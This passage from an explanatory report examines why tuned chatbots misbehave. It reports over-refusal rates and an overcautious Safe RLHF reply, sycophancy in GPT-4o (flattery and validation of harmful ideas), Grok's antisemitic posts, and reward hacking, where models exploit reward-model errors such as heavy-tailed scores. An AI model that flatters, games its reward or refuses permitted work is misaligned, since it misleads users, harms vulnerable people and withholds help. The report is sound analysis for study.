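The two causes can also combine. A shortcut makes harmless prompts look harmful to the model, and further training to refuse then makes it reject more of both kinds. A developer who measures only refusals of toxic prompts will miss both problems.

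### Frontier models in 2026

Anthropic's latest figures suggest that a model can improve on both counts at once. Its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) reports tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, on 61 forbidden cyber requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Each request was run ten times.

| Model | Forbidden requests refused | Permitted requests assisted |
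|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 98.9% |

If every permitted request that got no help counts as a refusal, the overall refusal rate rose only from 39 to 43 per cent. Yet harmful compliance halved, and over-refusal fell by a much larger proportion.

Models refuse harmless requests even less often on other topics. Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33 per cent of legitimate election requests, and Claude Opus 5.5, from September, refused none of the harmless questions in a test about nutrition, body image and eating disorders. *Section 8*, from a third party's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 0.04 per cent on child safety, down from 0.67 per cent for Opus 4.6. These are Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the rates are low partly because the harmless questions are easy.

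Progress has been uneven. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more. A month later, Anthropic said Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of its recent models.

Tests of the model alone also miss some of the refusals users see. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5.1 to block dangerous cyber requests, and deliberately sets them to block some harmless or borderline ones too. These classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but still block requests more readily than Opus 5's.

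A model can also be too cautious without refusing. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 dodged questions on sensitive political or social topics, or answered them too cautiously, slightly more often than most of Anthropic's recent models did. But in a separate test of political requests, it refused less often than Sonnet 5.

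## What happened when chatbots were tuned to please, to be playful and to be blunt?

Tuning a chatbot for users' approval should make it refuse less, because refusals usually displease users. It can also make the chatbot sycophantic, telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. This happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. Three months later Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X after a software update added an instruction to be blunt. From late 2025, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, a habit the company eventually traced to a reward for playfulness.

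Both companies explained these failures at more length than Google explained Gemini's. Outsiders have checked parts of the explanations, but they can't inspect the rewards and training data behind the two OpenAI cases.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI's main account of the episode is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to tone the model down, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

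The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI also lists worse effects, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In one of their examples, a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger when another user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for them.

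OpenAI trains these updates with several separately weighted reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of users and added fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

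The new proxy was users' approval at the moment of reading. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant may press the button at once, and if the business fails a year later, nobody goes back to change the rating. OpenAI had already conceded in a post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

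OpenAI hasn't published what the primary signal measured or how much influence it lost, but an example with invented numbers can show how such a signal stops restraining flattery. Suppose a model can give a plain answer or a flattering one, and the primary signal scores the plain answer 1 point higher. Developers then make three changes, each moving 10 per cent of the total weight from the primary signal to a new signal that scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. The plain answer still has the higher total score after two changes, but the flattering answer overtakes it after the third.

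| Changes adopted | Weight of the primary signal | Lead of the plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0 |
| One | 90% | 0.6 |
| Two | 80% | 0.2 |
| Three | 70% | −0.2 |

Each of these changes looks safe when developers test it alone, because the plain answer still scores well above the flattering one. With all three, the flattering answer scores higher, and reinforcement learning makes flattery more probable with each round. The real update was more complicated than this example because it also involved memory and fresher data, which aren't rewards. But OpenAI describes a similar pattern, in which each change had looked beneficial individually but the combination may have made the model more flattering.

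Unlike Kundu and colleagues' over-trained model, GPT-4o had a counterweight, but OpenAI diluted it by adding other signals, and nothing in the update prevented this.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared test questions, covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, discourages it. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for harm done by malicious users, while a sycophantic model lets down people who ask in good faith.

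OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their behaviour with other users'. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users responded best to the winning version, known internally as HH, and that it made them more likely to return each day.

These results were much weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had already trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test largely measured the same proxy again with new users. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them if the training works. OpenAI had no independent measure of quality like Gao and colleagues' gold model.

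Users' average rating could also have risen even if flattery appalled a minority of them. That would explain why a version that did well with test users drew so many complaints within hours of its release.

The people who tested the model by talking to it were a more independent check, and some of them told OpenAI that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few subjective impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

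Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off, too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team created the channel before the launch, as the article implies, OpenAI's account understates how specific the objection was.

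OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to block launches over faults in behaviour or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some users and said it would publish known limitations with its smaller updates.

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is less reassuring, because that also has to be measured by a proxy, and HH had scored better on an obvious one, daily return visits. OpenAI does not commit in either of its posts to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

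### How much of the GPT-4o explanation holds up?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting supports OpenAI's diagnosis. Their sources say that teams examined what had gone into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But this is still OpenAI's internal finding, reported by its staff, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. Nobody outside OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o without the new reward, and OpenAI doesn't report doing so. It presents its explanation as an early assessment. The rollback doesn't show whether the new reward was the cause, because it removed every change in the update at once.

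The version that OpenAI restored, called GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI went no further back because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

If the thumbs reward was new in the April update, it can't explain GG's behaviour. User feedback may have influenced earlier versions in some other way, since OpenAI's first post describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. It's also possible that something else was already causing the same kind of behaviour and the new reward made it worse.

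This also affects how much harm we can attribute to the faulty update. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was public for only about four days, so it can't account for conversations that went on for weeks or months. Case reports also can't establish how many of the crises would have happened with a less agreeable chatbot.

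OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating when it arrived in August 2025, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### The goblins

OpenAI also let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. The system prompt for one option, Nerdy, told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage that style. The true goal was presumably to provide an entertaining companion for users who wanted one. The proxy was the reward score, which turned out to be higher for responses that mentioned goblins.

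OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming.

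The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI checked which conversations mentioned goblins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

A playful system prompt could explain some of that difference without any fault in training. To check for a training fault, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited.

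Comparing answers to the same task is a good control because it rules out a whimsical question as the cause of both the goblin and the high score. It doesn't prove that the reward model was responding to the word itself. Answers with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have raised the score. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and scoring the same answers again, but it doesn't report doing so. The 76.2 per cent is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

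The distinction matters less for how the habit spreads, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't contribute to the score.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. This limit was sensible, but it didn't restrict where the model could use what it had learned. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions tripled from 60 to 180 per 10,000 responses with the prompt, they might rise from 1 to 3 without it.

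Some spillover is to be expected because the same parameters produce both kinds of response, as Lu and colleagues found with refusals.

Goblins also spread through the training data. The reward favours playful answers, and some of those mention goblins, so goblins appear in more of the model's answers as training continues. Developers then reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the whole answer, including the goblin, without a reward for playfulness. This makes the model more likely to mention goblins, and its new answers can become training examples in turn.

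Such a loop can compound over several generations. If each new model used "goblin" 2.75 times as often as the one before (a rise of 175 per cent), three generations would multiply the rate by about 21. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would show whether growth was this steady.

OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This is the best evidence that the habit persisted beyond the setting in which it was first rewarded. It is unclear how much of the habit came from reused data, because OpenAI didn't measure the effect of these words in the data.

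The reward may also have lacked a limit on repetition. One goblin in an answer can be charming, but when each answer is scored separately, the score cannot reflect that the same joke appeared in the previous fifty answers.

The habit was mostly harmless and the word "goblin" is rare, so OpenAI could track it unusually precisely. A search for the word finds nearly every case. Flattery is harder to count because someone must first decide whether, for example, a user's business plan deserved the praise.

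### Cleaning up after the goblins

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. The drop is weak evidence about the cause, because Nerdy had produced two-thirds of the mentions and retiring it would have reduced the total whatever the cause was. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI gave Codex a standing instruction not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

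That clause is an exception, so Codex may still discuss pigeons with someone writing software for a pigeon-racing club. The instruction hides the habit without removing it from the model.

People outside OpenAI noticed the model's habit of mentioning goblins before they had an explanation for it. In *Never Talk About Goblins*, Gizmodo puzzled over the instruction in the Codex prompt that banned the habit, and reported that a Google employee had posted chat logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 repeatedly used the word. OpenAI has also published a command that launches Codex without the ban, so others can examine the habit themselves.

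Outsiders can't examine the cause because the reward and the training data are private. OpenAI's internal evidence is much more specific than it was for GPT-4o, but the company still doesn't report training a comparable model without the suspect reward. If future models stop mentioning goblins, that won't show which remedy worked, since OpenAI changed the reward and the data together.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

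Grok answers posts on X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised late that Friday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the statement, and a repost called *Groks instructies* gives the technical details in full.

According to the statement, xAI updated some code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unintentionally added old, abandoned instructions to those Grok was already following. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. It said that the underlying language model was not the cause and that other services using its models were unaffected.

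The update added eleven instructions, many of them innocuous, such as replying in the language of the post. xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes, and blamed three:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
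- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

These lines might produce a livelier reply to a post about football, but following them under a hateful post meant matching the hatred and not worrying about causing offence. xAI said the lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. Musk had given a compatible explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

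xAI's stated goal for Grok was helpful and truthful replies. The instructions pursued bluntness and engagement in its place, with no exception for extremist threads. Nothing in them established that Grok's core values came first, either. As with Gemini's historical pictures, this was a badly scoped instruction and not overoptimisation. The fault appeared as soon as Grok met the wrong kind of post.

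According to xAI, a coding error that night brought back instructions that somebody had once thought would improve Grok's replies, but that xAI had since dropped. On that account, nobody was trying to make Grok blunter. xAI says it normally tests Grok's system prompt against the range of people who use X, but it doesn't explain why those tests didn't catch the update.

To correct Grok's behaviour, xAI deleted the added instructions and reorganised the code. It then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the fault, to confirm the fix. It also promised better monitoring and checks before release, and said it would publish Grok's new system prompt.

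### Was it the instructions xAI blamed?

xAI had made another change a few days earlier, and it had made that one on purpose. Over the 4 July weekend, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, the company updated Grok's public instructions so that it would not shy away from politically incorrect claims. The claims had to be substantiated, according to Fortune (2025), and the new prompt also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

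The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the Hitler posts to this deliberate change, but in its statement xAI blames only the accidental one. Both sets of instructions encouraged Grok to say things people might find offensive, so they may well have reinforced each other. In the statement, xAI gives no results from the ablations and doesn't say whether it tried removing the deliberate change as well.

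Some details fit xAI's explanation poorly. Engadget reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting, which copying the tone of a thread can't explain. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that the line about not being afraid to offend does not appear in the published history of Grok's prompts. xAI says the line was an old one that its code added separately, which could explain its absence, but the public record can't confirm where the line came from.

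The New York Times tested whether instructions alone can change Grok's answers. Its reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using system prompts that xAI had published at different times. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, it named the left.

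FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a passage reporting that, by 11 July, xAI's updates to Grok's prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but to the left on about a third. Grok's business version, which runs without these prompts, gave more neutral answers. A few sentences of instructions can therefore shift the model's answers considerably, though not always in the direction xAI seems to want.

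This is better outside evidence than exists for either OpenAI case, because the reporters could change the instructions and see the result. It supports xAI's claim that instructions could have caused the failure, but it doesn't test the three lines that xAI blamed, or hateful threads on X. A closer test would add the eleven instructions to Grok's prompt one at a time and show it the same posts, with and without the "politically incorrect" line. Giving the same material to other companies' models would show whether Grok's training had made it unusually easy to push into this failure, which Czopek thinks likely.

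xAI apparently didn't regard its deliberate change as the main cause, since it removed the "politically incorrect" line after the incident and restored it on 15 July. By then Grok's posts had caused a new problem. According to an xAI update that Willison (2025) quotes, the newly released Grok 4 would search the web when asked for its surname, because it didn't have one, and sometimes found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. OpenAI's goblins had returned through training data, whereas Grok's nickname came back through a search engine. xAI changed the prompts again.

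Grok has become harder to check. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July on questions about abortion. On the first question, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34 per cent of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. The comparison doesn't show whether xAI intended the change. No one can repeat the Grok 3 tests, because that model, which was probably behind the posts of July 2025, is no longer available.

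## Which limits on tuning prevent overshoot, and what do they cost?

OpenAI and xAI repaired their chatbots after users had seen the faults, by restoring an older model, deleting instructions or removing a reward. Developers can also limit the tuning itself by restricting how much the model changes, how long training runs, how much harm they will accept or how high a score they reward. Or they can change what the score measures so that tuning needs less restraint. Each method relies on knowledge that developers may not have, and most give up some of the improvement tuning could have made.

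### A price on leaving the reference model

The most common limit is the KL penalty. Instead of maximising the reward model's score $r$ alone, developers train the model to maximise

$$E[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ is the price, in points of reward, of each nat of KL divergence. The model that does this best multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by a factor that depends on the reply's score:

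$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Lowering $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model, until it writes almost only the highest-scoring replies. The change can be abrupt. Suppose the reference model writes a certain piece of nonsense once in a million replies, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above everything else. The best model under the penalty writes the nonsense 2 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.8 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.5$.

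The KL penalty does help in practice. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tuned a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one to measure true quality, much as Gao and colleagues had done. The untuned model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. Tuning without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while tuning with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. However, the 16.81 comes from the best of several values of $\beta$, which they picked using the true score. A developer who can't see the true score would have to guess $\beta$.

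### When almost no movement is enough

A KL penalty may not prevent overshoot, because a model can sometimes exploit the reward model's errors without moving far from the reference model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's scores have a heavy tail, then for any target score and any KL limit, however small, some model reaches the target within the limit. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart, because such a model can get a very high proxy reward while being no better than the reference model.

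A tuned model can exploit the objective by writing replies with extremely high scores, but only very rarely. Suppose a reply from the reference model scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and the tuned model makes such replies more common without changing anything else.

| Score of the rare replies | Reference model writes one | Tuned model writes one | Gain in average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
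| Above 1,000 | Once in a billion | Once in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 100,000 | Once in 10¹⁵ | Once in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| Above 10 million | Once in 10²¹ | Once in a million | 15 | 0.00003 |

The gain stays the same because the replies get rarer as fast as their scores rise. The KL divergence shrinks because it grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a reply becomes more common. In the last row, 999,999 replies in a million are no better than before. This couldn't happen with normally distributed scores. If their standard deviation were 1, a KL divergence of 0.0024 could raise the average by at most 0.07.

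The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about a common variant in which developers keep adjusting $\beta$ to hold KL near a fixed target. With KL fixed, a model can raise its score by writing better replies, by exploiting errors more often, or by exploiting bigger errors. Exploiting bigger errors takes almost no extra KL, so once the average score is high, the model raises its score more by giving up quality and using the KL to exploit them.

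By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks, provided that quality has no upper bound. This result requires independence. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly. Its scores for middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the average, have a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Nothing in this example has a heavy tail, and the error averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, about one draw in 800 is a middling answer that scores above 6, while an outstanding answer reaches that score about once in a billion draws, so selecting the top scorers yields middling answers.

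### What real reward models look like

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

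Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one scored about 2 points above the average but was extremely improbable. A model that wrote it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03. An attack like the one in the table would therefore gain very little for so much KL divergence against Starling, although a better search might still find a more effective sequence.

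If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, overoptimisation shouldn't happen, yet Gao and colleagues measured it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors and quality are related, so that the features which earn undeserved reward also make replies worse. OpenAI's reward models might also have had heavier tails than the open ones. They conclude that in either case the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

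A commenter on the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that developers could average several judges to lighten the tail of the error distribution. If each judge's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, averaging ten independent judges makes large errors about a hundred times rarer, but the tail keeps the same shape, so strong enough optimisation can still exploit it. The commenter also doubts that judges' errors would be independent in practice.

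### Limiting where a system ends up

A KL penalty can also fail to prevent harm when a system takes many actions in a row, because small changes to each action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator in which software gives insulin to diabetic patients. The true goal is the patients' health, but the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Software trained on this proxy can give slightly less insulin at each step, until the patients' glucose levels are far outside the healthy range.

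They therefore penalise changes in the system's occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities after and before tuning, while $\chi^2$ averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. If tuning makes something a thousand times more common, each occurrence counts as 6.9 in KL and 999 in $\chi^2$.

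Their main theorem gives a minimum for the true improvement. Let $r$ now stand for the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference system, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a $\chi^2$ of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the theorem no longer rules out harm.

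Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in several simulators. In one, software sets the level of lockdown during a pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political consequences.

| Training | True reward, glucose (thousands) | True reward, pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference system) | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 |
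| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Every penalty prevented disaster, but in these two simulators the KL penalty on actions did little more than reproduce the reference system. With the new penalty, tuning achieved 86 per cent of the possible improvement for glucose but only 11 per cent for the pandemic, so a limit that prevents disaster can still block most of the improvement.

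Which part of the change matters depends on the failure. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL has the same weakness with heavy tails when it measures states visited instead of actions. Chi-squared handles heavy tails better. The three tuned models in the table of rare replies would have $\chi^2$ values of about 100,000, 10 million and a billion, so the penalty for the trick would grow as the replies got rarer. This protection requires the scores to have a finite variance, and scores with the heaviest tails don't.

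For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, limiting states is the same as limiting actions, so the only real change is the switch from KL to $\chi^2$. True quality was 16.94 with $\chi^2$ and 16.81 with KL, a gap smaller than the spread between KL training runs. The case for limiting states is stronger for agents that use tools over many steps, as Laidlaw and colleagues expected. Their method is also harder to apply, because developers can't calculate the divergence between occupancy measures directly and have to train another network to estimate it.

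### Stopping before the turn

Developers can also end training early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain geometrically why quality starts to fall and give a rule for stopping before it does. They describe a system by how often it takes each action in each situation. Any reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it defines a direction. The possible systems fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the system in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides it along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

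A two-variable example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a chatbot has warmth $x$ and accuracy $y$, both nonnegative, with $2x + y \le 6$. The proxy is $x$, and the true value is $x + y$.

| Stage of training | Warmth (the proxy) | Accuracy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Boundary reached | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| End | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Until it reaches the boundary, the chatbot becomes warmer without losing accuracy. After that, each unit of warmth costs two units of accuracy.

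The chatbot also gains warmth more slowly along the boundary, because part of its movement now goes into losing accuracy. The stopping rule uses this slowdown as a warning. If $\theta$ is the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the proxy's direction and the true goal's, training should stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{length of the proxy's weight vector}$$

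In the example, the proxy has length 1 and rises by 1 per unit of distance at first, then by 0.45 along the boundary. The angle between warmth and the sum of warmth and accuracy is 45 degrees, so the threshold is the sine of that angle, 0.71. Because 0.45 is below the threshold, the rule stops training at the boundary, where the true value peaks. If the developer were sure the angle was below 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.34 and training would run to the end. That would also be correct, since sliding along the boundary doesn't reduce the value of any goal within 20 degrees of pure warmth.

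Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule never lets true reward fall, provided that the angle $\theta$ is an upper bound and the proxy's rate of gain keeps slowing. If the rate doesn't keep slowing, training may stop at a worse point than necessary, but true reward still won't fall. Setting $\theta$ too small is more dangerous, because the rule may then give no protection.

They tested the rule on small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

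The loss comes from preparing for the worst goal the angle allows. Suppose the developer of the warm chatbot allows for an angle of 45 degrees, but the true angle is only 10 because accuracy hardly matters to users. Stopping at the boundary yields a true value of 2.3 (with the goal's weights scaled to length 1), while training to the end would have yielded 3.0.

The rule is also hard to apply to a language model, where the list of situations and actions is enormous and nobody knows the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a more expensive measure of the true goal, such as expert judgement. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so they recommend stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it can't be optimised further.

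A safety margin is still a guess when developers don't know where overshoot begins, but they don't need to know this before training. They can pause at intervals, ask people to compare new outputs with those from the previous checkpoint, and keep the last version that improved. Human comparisons are expensive, which is why Gao and colleagues used a gold model instead. The comparisons also detect only declines that judges can see in the outputs for the prompts they are given.

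### A ceiling on harm

Stopping early limits everything that training does. A constraint limits one thing and lets the rest continue. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, apply this to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and label each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and labels train a cost model $C$, whose scores are positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. The tuned model then has to

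$$\text{maximise } E[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C(x,y)] \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the highest average cost that the developer will accept.

Software enforces the limit with a multiplier, $\lambda$, which sets how much harm counts against helpfulness. Training alternates between improving the model at the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, (\bar{C}_k - \tau)$$

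where $\bar{C}_k$ is a running average of the cost and $\alpha$ controls the speed of adjustment. In their second round of training, Dai and colleagues started with $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\tau = -3$. Suppose the average cost is 2, which exceeds the limit by 5. The logarithm of $\lambda$ then rises by $0.04 \times 0.5 \times 5 = 0.1$, and $\lambda$ rises from 0.500 to 0.553. Harm's share of the total weight, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, goes from 33.3 to 35.6 per cent. If the average cost later falls to −5, which is 2 below the limit, the next update lowers $\lambda$ to 0.529 and helpfulness regains some influence.

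Unlike the adjustable multiplier, a fixed weighted sum, $R - \nu C$, rewards further harmlessness at the same rate however safe the model has become, so a model can keep learning to refuse long after refusals have stopped preventing harm. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

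The advantage may be partly convenience. In a well-behaved problem, the value on which $\lambda$ settles would also work as a fixed weight, and a developer could find it by trying enough weights. A better fixed weight could have existed between 2 and 5. But a developer can more easily say how much harm is acceptable than how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth, and the multiplier converts that limit on harm into a weight.

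Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 per cent for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45 per cent. Human judges' ratings of helpfulness also rose, implying that they would prefer the final model's answers to Alpaca's about 89 per cent of the time. The constraint can't account for all of the improvement, because Dai and colleagues also collected new adversarial prompts before the second and third rounds.

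Asking crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and safety separately was useful in itself. They agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, but only 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. Ordinary RLHF, using single preferences over the same first-round responses, made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than the constrained method did.

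None of these figures measures over-refusal separately. One published reply suggests that a ceiling on harm doesn't prevent every kind of excess. When asked what the ideal murder weapon would be, the final model declines to answer, then recommends the police, the Department of Justice and a local crisis centre with 24-hour confidential support. Kundu and colleagues' over-trained model also tended to add referrals like these.

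### Averages, and what they hide

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to satisfy the constraint, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they constrained the average instead. If the limit is zero, a model that writes ninety answers with a harm score of −1 and ten with a score of +9 satisfies it exactly, although a tenth of its answers are harmful. The model could also offset a few dangerous answers by making its safe ones even blander.

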